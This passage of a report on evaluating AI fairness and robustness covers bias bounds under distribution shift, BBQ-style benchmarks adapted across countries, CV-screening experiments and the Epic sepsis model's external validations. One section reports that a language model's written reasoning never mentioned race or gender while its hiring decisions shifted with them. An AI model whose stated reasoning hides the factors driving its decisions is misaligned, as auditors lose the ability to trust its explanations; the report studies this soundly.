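If an evaluator can say in advance how different the new site might be, mathematics can give a worst case. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive such limits for several metrics and types of shift. For selection rates in two groups, when only base rates change, the limit is:

gap at the target ≤ gap at the source + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

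B₁ and B₂ are the most that each group's base rate could change. Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in city two, where the gap in selection rates is 0.07, and expects group B's base rate elsewhere to differ by at most 0.2. The tool's TPR minus its FPR is 0.7, so the gap elsewhere can be at most 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.21. The gap is 0.21 in city one, where group B's base rate is 0.2 lower. If the base rate were 0.2 higher instead, the gap would again be 0.07, but in group B's favour. The formula doesn't account for the direction of the change, so its bound is often larger than the actual gap.

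A more accurate tool can have a less stable gap in selection rates between groups. Random selection, for example, has equal true and false positive rates, so changes in base rates don't affect its gap.

When the inputs change, the limit on how much the gap can grow depends on how much more or less common each kind of person becomes. For each group, let ω be the frequency of a given set of inputs at the target divided by its frequency at the source. The gap can grow by at most the sum, over the two groups, of √(β(1 − β) × Var(ω)), where β is the group's selection rate at the source. Suppose that at the source a tool selects half of each group, and half of each group has a degree. At the new site, the share with a degree is 60% in one group and 40% in the other. Within each group, ω is then 1.2 for half of the source population and 0.8 for the other half. Its variance is 0.04, so each group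 adds √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1, and a gap of zero could grow to 0.2. It would reach 0.2 if the tool selected exactly the people with degrees.

To use these limits, an evaluator needs the source results and a believable maximum shift for each group, and good reason to think only one type of shift is present. Chen and colleagues tested the limits on models that predict income from census data, comparing men with women. For models moved from 2014 to 2018 in the same state, the limit exceeded the real change but was of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the limit on selection rates was useful only at some thresholds. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness with a different measure of shift, the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another.

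Chen and colleagues state that their limits cannot simply be added together for a compound shift. The shifts in both of Schrouff and colleagues' medical cases were compound, so the limits would not have applied. The limits are more useful as a warning that nobody should rely on the source result if even a modest assumed shift would push the gap past the pass mark.

### Predicting the target result by re-weighting

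An evaluator with some information about the new site can re-weight the old records to resemble it. In city one, 20% of group B is qualified, and in city two 40% is. The evaluator therefore gives each qualified person in the city one records a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each unqualified person a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people selected then count as 320 and 60, or 380 out of 1,000. This selection rate of 38% matches the rate in city two.

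The evaluator may not need to know who is qualified in city two. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* shows that, if only base rates have changed, an evaluator can estimate the fairness gaps from outcomes at the source and unlabelled data from the target. In the example, the tool selects 38% of group B in city two. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, group B's base rate must be (0.38 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.4.

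This is valid only if nothing else has changed. The tool would also select 38% if group B's base rate were still 0.2 and its false positive rate had risen to 27.5%, perhaps because unqualified applicants had learned what the tool selects for. The calculation would still give a base rate of 0.4, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that error rates were equal. Re-weighting cannot represent people who never appeared in the source data, and it becomes unreliable when a few records carry very large weights.

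### Choosing or retraining a model

Image models trained to recognise disease often also learn to recognise a patient's age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues measured this by training a second model to predict those characteristics from the first model's internal representation of the image. They compared ways of choosing a model using only source data, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside datasets, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source data. Of the six training methods, one that removes demographic information did best.

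The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the strength of the evidence, because it seems to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 combinations, which share datasets and models. Smaller gaps in error rates at the source also tended to come with larger calibration differences between groups.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for more caution about removing demographic information. If the information helps a model predict the outcome, and the new site resembles the old one, removing it makes predictions worse. If it does not help, a well-trained model would not use it anyway. Removal can improve predictions at the new site only if the information has a misleading link to the outcome at the old site that disappears at the new one.

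The test used 660 training runs on five medical image datasets with known biases added. Ordinary models and models trained to remove demographic information were then compared for accuracy on data without the added bias. Removing the information helped the disadvantaged group when the bias lay in how that group's images looked and the group was also easy to recognise from the images. It gave little benefit when the bias came from base rates or wrong labels. Where groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

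Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates on real outside data, while Jones and colleagues measured accuracy under artificial biases, so their results do not directly conflict. Both could be true if removing demographic information closes gaps partly by making the model worse for the better-served group. It is therefore reasonable to pick candidate models that encode less demographic information, but the new site still has to test their accuracy for each group.

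Other remedies have had mixed results too. *FairGen* (2026) generates synthetic medical images to improve results for underrepresented groups. On three outside datasets, its accuracy remained competitive, but it improved some fairness metrics at the expense of others. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined how a model that predicts prolonged opioid use performed on US Veterans Health Administration patients. Retraining raised the model's AUROC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and those with severe coexisting illnesses. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added intensive care records from other sources to the training data. The change in a group's results was not significantly related to the number of records added for that group or the similarity of the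 added source. A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding data, even from a similar source, will reduce disparities between groups.

### Re-testing at the new site

Because no remedy is reliable without local data, the new site has to run its own test. Few studies test fairness this way. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of systems that classify ultrasound images. Only 27 tested the system on data from a new centre, and only 11 compared groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 set a threshold in advance for what would count as fair.

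A local test can follow these steps:

1. The site records the system version, threshold, groups, metric, pass mark and rule for uncertainty before anyone sees local results.
2. It runs the system on local cases without letting staff act on the output. Schrouff and colleagues recommend such an observational phase before a system affects care. It also prevents the system from influencing the outcomes that will be used to judge it.
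3. It checks selection rates, which need only the system's outputs and people's groups. A large change from the source is an early warning.
4. It collects true outcomes in the same way for every group and calculates error rates with margins of error.
5. It compares each group's rates with those at the source, to see whose results changed.
6. If it then changes the threshold or retrains the model, it tests again on new local records.

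Collecting enough outcomes usually takes the most work. Suppose a system has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, and the site wants to measure the gap between them to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The site then needs about 490 people in each group who truly have the outcome. If a fifth of a group has it, the site must follow about 2,500 people from that group. If one in twenty has it, the number is nearly 10,000. A small clinic cannot do this alone, so it would have to accept a wider margin of error or pool records with other clinics after checking that they are similar.

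*KAISEN* (2026) points out that an audit may find no disparity for three reasons: there is none, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in each case, which is another reason to report the smallest detectable gap, as Ferrara proposes.

An average for the whole site can also hide which patients are at risk. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides a new hospital's patients into those who resemble the development data and those who do not. The model did markedly worse on the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals the paper discusses. These patients were a substantial share of the total at three hospitals and a small share at the other two. If most of them belong to one ethnic or age group, the model's worse performance on them helps to explain a fairness gap. The hospital can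 then refer unfamiliar patients to a doctor while it collects data to improve the model.

A local result is no longer reliable once the site or the system changes. A new scanner, a new way of recording diagnoses or a merger with another clinic can cause one of the shifts described above. Software settings also matter. Some systems that generate or reconstruct medical images build each one in many small steps, and an operator can reduce the number of steps to save time. *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) proves that fairness under one such setting does not guarantee fairness under another, although the proof does not show how often a serious disparity would arise. The paper recommends repeating the evaluation on the same patients whenever the number or timing of the steps changes.

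## Testing language models across languages and uses

A hospital that re-tests a diagnostic model knows who its patients are and what the model should predict, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed population or task. The same model may screen CVs in Manila, write bedtime stories in Madrid and draft doctors' letters in Boston. Each use involves different people and different kinds of error, so there is no single table of counts from which to calculate a true positive rate. The training data cannot supply a population either because, as Anthis, Lum and colleagues point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), a body of text is not a list of people with recorded characteristics.

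Developers usually report results from bias benchmarks instead. These are fixed sets of prompts that test whether a model's answers follow stereotypes or change with the group mentioned. They measure associations in text, so their construct validity depends on whether those associations predict unfair treatment in a particular use.

### How BBQ works

*BBQ* (2021), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues, introduced the widely used Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its questions come from 325 templates, each based on a documented stereotype in the United States. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is "Who is bad at maths?", and the options are the girl, the boy, and a phrase meaning "unknown", such as "cannot be determined". The context is ambiguous, so the third option is correct.

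The template also includes the opposite question, "Who is good at maths?", so that a tester can distinguish a stereotype about maths from a general tendency to answer "the girl". A disambiguated version adds a sentence that settles the answer. The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of these questions and contradicts it in the other half. Filling the templates with different groups and wordings produces 58,492 questions.

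An answer counts as biased if it fits the stereotype, such as "the girl" for the first question or "the boy" for the second. The bias score for disambiguated questions is:

2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the score is the same expression multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 800 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 150 and contradicts it in 50. Its score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, or (150 − 50) ÷ 1,000. A second model that follows the stereotype 450 times and contradicts it 350 times also scores 0.10, so the bias score should be reported with accuracy to show that the second model makes unfounded guesses about people four times as often.

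Papers that report BBQ-style scores don't all use the same formula. For disambiguated questions, the Korean version subtracts accuracy on questions that contradict the stereotype from accuracy on those that fit it. This gives the same score as the original formula if the model never answers "unknown". But a model that gets all 100 stereotype-fitting questions right, and for the other 100 gives 50 right answers and 50 "unknowns", scores 0.33 on the original formula and 0.50 on the Korean one. *MASCRDM* (2026) uses a version that avoids division by zero. With that version, a model that answered "unknown" to every disambiguated question would score −100 on a scale from −100 to 100, the same as a model that always contradicted stereotypes.

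Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero on BBQ does not prove that a model is unbiased, since each category has only about 25 templates. They also say nobody should use BBQ as evidence of how a model behaves in another culture.

### Adapting BBQ to other countries

Several teams have since rebuilt BBQ for their own countries. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with a Korean version, *KoBBQ*, by sorting the American templates into those they could translate, those whose stereotype exists in Korea but targets a different group, and those that did not fit. Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) did the same for Spain in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, as did Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) for Bangladesh in *BanglaBBQ*. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) describes a similar sorting for the Philippines.

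| Country | Translated | Kept with changes | Removed as unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 107 | 42 | 48 |
| Spain | 145 | 68 | 21 |
| Bangladesh | 76 | 64 | 203 |

The rows do not measure how much each country differs from the United States, because the teams counted differently. The Korean figures for templates kept count those that remained after a public survey. The Bangladeshi total includes templates about combinations of characteristics, which the Spanish team left out. The Bangladeshi team also removed all the templates on sexual orientation because it wanted local communities to lead that work, although such stereotypes do exist in Bangladesh.

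Stereotypes about age and disability mostly still applied after translation, but those about race, nationality and religion mostly did not. In Spain, 23 of the 25 age templates needed no change to the group they described, compared with 4 of the 30 on race and ethnicity. In Korea, none of the templates on race, ethnicity or nationality carried over unchanged. In Bangladesh, the team removed 20 of the 25 religion templates, mostly because they concerned groups rarely found there, such as Mormons, or reflected Western views of Muslims.

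Some changes are small, such as replacing Walmart with the Korean chain E-Mart. Others switch the group that the stereotype targets. BBQ links drug use to poor people, but in Korea the stereotype concerns rich people, so a literal translation would count the Korean stereotype as an unbiased answer. A template about Americans' obsession with guns had no Korean equivalent. The Korean team also wrote new templates, including some on regional origin and family structure, and kept 119 of them after the survey.

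Jin and colleagues report that the Chinese version, CBBQ, based its categories on Chinese employment law, news and social media. The Japanese version, *JBBQ* (2024), started from the English questions but covers only five of the nine categories. According to *LLM-jp* (2024), it omits nationality, race, religion and socio-economic status. A low score on JBBQ therefore provides no evidence about how a model treats ethnic minorities in Japan.

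Developers of a bias benchmark also have to decide which stereotypes exist in a society. The Korean team asked 100 people about each stereotype and dropped those that more than half did not recognise. The Spanish team collected 705 survey answers, though mainly from majority groups. In Bangladesh, three students judged the English version of each new template, and 372 of 466 passed, while the students who judged the Bangla versions would have kept 396. All four models that Gomes and colleagues tested were more biased on the templates that passed than on those that failed, so a benchmark full of stereotypes that local people do not recognise is likely to understate bias.

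### How scores and rankings changed

Jin and colleagues compared their Korean questions with a machine translation of the same BBQ templates, using six models from 2023. The bias scores below are for ambiguous questions.

| Model | Same groups: adapted | Same groups: machine-translated | Changed groups: adapted | Changed groups: machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoAlpaca | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
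| GPT-4 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| CLOVA-X | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.026 | −0.003 |
| Claude 2 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| Claude 1 | 0.296 | 0.205 | 0.092 | 0.045 |

Machine translation lowered every score but did not change the ranking for stereotypes that target the same group in both countries. The ranking also changed for stereotypes whose target group differs. GPT-4 was the least biased of the six models on the adapted questions but fourth on the translated ones, where CLOVA-X, a Korean model, was the least biased. Several of these gaps are tiny, so the exact order means little, but the two sets of questions would still have led a buyer comparing GPT-4 and CLOVA-X to opposite choices.

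Poor comprehension probably explains part of the lower bias scores, since a model that misreads the scene has less chance to apply a stereotype to it. On disambiguated questions about unchanged groups, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% on the adapted text to 86% on the machine translation. KoAlpaca's bias scores were low for a similar reason, as it mostly chose at random between the two people.

Researchers still use machine-translated bias tests. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes testing GPT-4 on BBQ questions machine-translated into five languages. Three of the test's five categories were nationality, race and religion, the ones that carry over worst.

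In newer models, the language of a test affects the results even when the questions have been adapted. Gomes and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on parallel English and Bangla questions. All four favoured the stereotyped answer in ambiguous contexts in both languages, but the effect of switching language differed between models, so no single correction could convert an English score into a Bangla one.

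### Benchmark scores and realistic tasks

Even in English, a benchmark is useful to a buyer only if models that do well on it also do well in real use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender and occupation stereotypes in *Bias in Language Models*. Their benchmark, adapted from the BIG-bench collection, gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. They chose it over the BBQ benchmark because it was easier to turn into a longer task.

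For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations and generated at least 30 texts for each occupation and task. They calculated three metrics: distance from an even split between men and women, overall lean towards men, and agreement with occupational stereotypes. Seven models, from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families, could take both kinds of test. These are the rank correlations between the benchmark and each task:

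| Task | Distance from even split | Lean towards men | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

On every metric, the benchmark rated the middle-sized of three Llama-2 models as the least biased. Only three of the nine realistic measurements agreed, which is the number expected by chance. Agreement was closest on the overall lean towards men in stories and profiles, but the same metric gave the opposite result in English lessons.

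With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, nobody has established the relationship buyers rely on. Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. Across all nine models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the average correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A more realistic benchmark would therefore not be enough if it was built for a different use.

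### Hiring prompts with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the prompt more realistic without changing the task. They gave models real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Because the CVs were otherwise identical, differences in qualifications could not cause a gap in interview rates, as they can when comparing real groups of applicants.

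Karvonen and Marks included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, in every prompt. In a plain prompt, these instructions kept bias close to zero, as earlier studies had found. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across the main tests was 12 points. All the gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers removed the diversity language from Meta's text.

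The simple and realistic tests agreed in one condition, where the three commercial models had to write out brief reasoning before deciding. The company details then produced no measurable bias. The bias returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, which would have hidden any gap.

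Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem, so an auditor has to compare their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The experiment was still simpler than a real hiring process, with no detailed job descriptions and only two racial groups and two genders. But any employer's prompt might contain the details the experiment added, so finding no bias with a prompt that lacks them is weak evidence that the deployed tool is unbiased.

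### Can a general-purpose model be certified as fair?

Anthis and colleagues argue that no model can be fair across all its uses, even with perfect measurement. As part of their case, which extends the problem of the two cities, they cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on. A recidivism tool can be adjusted for one jurisdiction, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to one population.

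Information that a model should ignore in one use may also be necessary in another. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Removing this information from the model would make it fairer for lending but worse for medicine. Testing models separately is also not enough when they are used together. If one model summarises CVs and another ranks the summaries, each could pass its own fairness test and the pair could still disadvantage a group.

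This argument is strong against a general certificate but much weaker against a claim about one use, and Anthis and colleagues also want evaluators to test such claims. They acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically or measure how far a model could partly satisfy fairness metrics in practice. Most evaluators need that measurement, because pass marks normally allow some gap.

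Karvonen and Marks's remedy also partly answers the argument about conflicting uses. They found the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was screening CVs. This reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Because the change applies only while the model runs, a hospital could use the same model without it. Anthis and colleagues had called such task-specific precision infeasible with the methods of the time. However, the result covers only hiring and a few open models, and a small gap can still matter. If an employer interviewed 10% of one group and 7.5% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.75, below the usual pass mark of 0.8.

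Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that the main problem is evaluation. They argue that fairness findings for generative models do not accumulate because researchers use different prompts, settings and scoring methods and often do not report them. To illustrate, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often the texts contained stereotype keywords and flagged any group with a rate above 5%.

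| Type of prompt | Highest rate in any group | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | flagged |
| Continue a story | 23% | flagged |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% | flagged |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% | not flagged |

The verdict clearly depends on the prompt, but the experiment is weaker evidence about fairness between groups than the paper suggests. The rule flags high rates rather than differences between groups. Stories exceeded 5% for all four groups, perhaps because stories contain more of these words whoever they are about. The margins are also small. Each group had about 200 texts per type of prompt, so the memo's 4% is about 8 texts and the job applicant's 6.5% is about 13. Across repeat runs with different random seeds, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

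Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" to accompany any fairness claim about a generative system. The card has eight parts: the model and system version, intended use, harms considered, groups, test procedure, metrics and decision rules, mitigations, and monitoring after release. It must also report refusals by group. Vladimirova and colleagues cite work by Khorramrouz and Levy showing that safety filters refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion mentioned, a difference that an audit would miss if it discarded refusals.

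They expect the objection, based on Anthis and colleagues, that fairness should be left to local control, and answer that local decisions also need comparable evidence. To critics who might call the card a box-ticking exercise, they respond that it standardises disclosure without defining fairness. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that produce favourable results, and that a card cannot make a commercial system reproducible if its owner keeps changing it.

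The card would let a reader see why two results differ, but it would not make either result apply to a third use. The low correlations between results on Lum and colleagues' tasks suggest that applying results to new uses is the harder problem. Anthis and colleagues are right that a general certificate would be too broad a guarantee, but a documented result for a named use is still worth having.

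### Choosing and documenting a test

Suppose an employer wants a language model to screen CVs in Korean. An English BBQ score provides almost no evidence of how fairly the model will do this. A KoBBQ score is better for finding stereotypes worth investigating, such as those about regional origin, but it does not measure hiring decisions. The main test should use the employer's own prompt, including its company description, selection rule and answer format, on Korean CVs that differ only in names or other details that signal group membership. Local people should check that these details signal the intended group.

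The number of CVs needed depends on how often a changed name changes the decision. If that happens for 10% of CVs, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 960 CVs. Running the model repeatedly on 100 CVs reduces the randomness in its answers but not the chance involved in which CVs were chosen, so it can't replace a larger sample.

The employer should then vary what its recruiters are likely to change, such as the prompt's wording, the company text and the strictness of the rule, and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also run a test with real applicants alongside the paired test, since a tool can treat identical CVs the same and still favour experience that one group has had less chance to gain.

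The record should include the full prompts, the model version and date, the sampling settings, the language, who adapted the questions, and the exact scoring formula. It should also count the answers left out of the scoring. Jin and colleagues excluded replies that did not pick one of the options, which made up 6.8% of CLOVA-X's answers but less than 0.5% of GPT-4's. If a hiring tool gives unusable replies more often for one group, those applicants may never reach a recruiter, so the employer should count those replies as rejections unless a person reviews the applications.

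## Measuring robustness: which changes a test covers

A robustness score measures how well a model handles a set of changes chosen by the tester. The set might include tiny alterations to an image, common faults such as blur, new photographs from another place or year, or rewordings of a prompt. A model can do well on one set and badly on another, so a buyer needs to know which set the tester used.

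### Worst-case accuracy

For small alterations, testers usually report worst-case accuracy. An answer counts as right only if it stays right under every allowed change. For n test cases with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, the worst-case accuracy of a model f is:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here δ is a change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size and r is the largest size allowed. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

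The result depends on the limit and on how the tester measures the size of a change. Suppose two models use four sensor readings to decide whether a machine is safe to run. Model A classifies the machine as safe if the first reading is above zero. Model B does so if the sum of all four is above zero. The machine is safe in all 100 test cases. The readings are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in 60 cases, and 0.2, 1, 1 and 1 in the other 40. "Total" change below means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the readings.

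| Allowed change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 0.5 in each reading | 60% | 100% |
| Up to 0.7 in each reading | 60% | 40% |
| Up to 1.4 in total | 0% | 40% |

Raising the limit for each reading from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the ranking. Model B's sums are 2.4 and 3.2, and they can now fall by 2.8 instead of 2. Switching to a limit on the total size of the changes reverses it again. Four changes of 0.7 have a total size of 1.4, so the last row allows every change that the row above it allows. It also allows a fall of 1.4 in the first reading alone, which makes Model A wrong every time.

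With a real neural network, a tester can rarely check every allowed change. Most testers search for damaging ones instead, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

Changes to a prompt have no natural measure of size, so the tester has to list the rewordings or give the rule that generates them. The score also depends on how many rewordings there are. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten versions right only about 60% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the drop is smaller in practice. The list can also leave out the change that matters most, such as the company description in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment.

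### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

Artificial changes are much easier to test than natural ones, so it would be useful if robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked whether it does by testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The artificial changes included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and attacks that altered each pixel very slightly. The natural changes came from unmodified photographs and video frames.

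A model that does well on ordinary images usually does well on changed ones too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the changed images from its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

Effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

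Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the changed images, where the curve predicts 70%. Its effective robustness is +5 points. Another model falls from 90% to 76%, where the curve predicts 80%, so its effective robustness is −4 points. The second model still makes slightly fewer mistakes on the changed images, so a buyer who expects only such images should choose it.

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' recreated ImageNet test set. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur, were better predictors than the average across all corruptions, but none predicted consistently.

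Training against attacks helped with one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. Models trained this way were more accurate than predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But the training also lowered their general accuracy. On the hardest frames in the two collections, models of one common design were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than they would have been without it. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer who offers a corruption score as a forecast of accuracy on new photographs should have to show that newer models do.

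Ordinary accuracy is often a better guide to accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared source and target accuracy in experiments with more than 3,000 models. When plotted on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets. Source accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in target accuracy on the recreated ImageNet test set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The models kept their ranking on the target data, but their accuracy dropped.

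Other pairs of datasets did not fit this pattern. For models first trained on ImageNet, source accuracy explained 88% of the variation in accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, but for models trained from scratch it explained only 54%. The most worrying exception involved models trained to detect tumours in tissue samples. At a new hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently, models with 95% accuracy on samples from the source hospitals scored anywhere from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers.

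Higher source accuracy can even go with lower target accuracy, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. When this happens, a developer who picks the model with the highest source accuracy will miss the best one for the target. The safest way to find out which pattern applies is to score several models on labelled cases from the target.

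Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed too. Rankings carried over well between the library collections in *SHELF* but inconsistently between the capsule-camera datasets. Lum and colleagues found low correlations between tasks for language models that write text, but they were measuring bias, which carries over less reliably than accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether accuracy follows a line. Still, a pattern in image classifiers is a poor reason to expect a language model's benchmark score to predict its accuracy on an employer's own prompts.

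### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient record software, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

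*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. In 183 of the stays with an alert, or about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

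Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do first, and had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

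The objection about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, but it implies that Epic's published figures did not describe what a hospital would get by using the model without tuning it.

The two sets of figures also measured different things. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan account, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition of sepsis, and it does not show how much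 each contributed.

Comparisons between hospitals that use the same definition are more informative. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list one study of nine hospitals in which the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patel and colleagues pooled the nine-hospital study with two from Michigan and found an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

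The scoring rules changed the result as much as the hospital did. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) varied which risk scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model counted. Two studies examined version 2, which Epic released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) varied the definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared using one score per hospital stay with using every score from the stay.

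| Study | Scoring rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, version 1 | All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| | Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| | Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 |
| Dutta and colleagues, version 2 | Definition for hospital quality reporting | 0.94 |
| | Definition common in research (Sepsis-3) | 0.89 |
| | Definition for public health surveillance | 0.85 |
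| Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 | Highest score per stay | 0.86 |
| | Every score | 0.62 |

The 0.47 means that the first version was no better than guessing before doctors started to act. Its inputs included antibiotics, so much of its apparent skill probably came from treatment doctors had already begun. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. AUROC can't show whether outcomes improved, because it measures how well a model ranks patients, not what staff do with the alerts.

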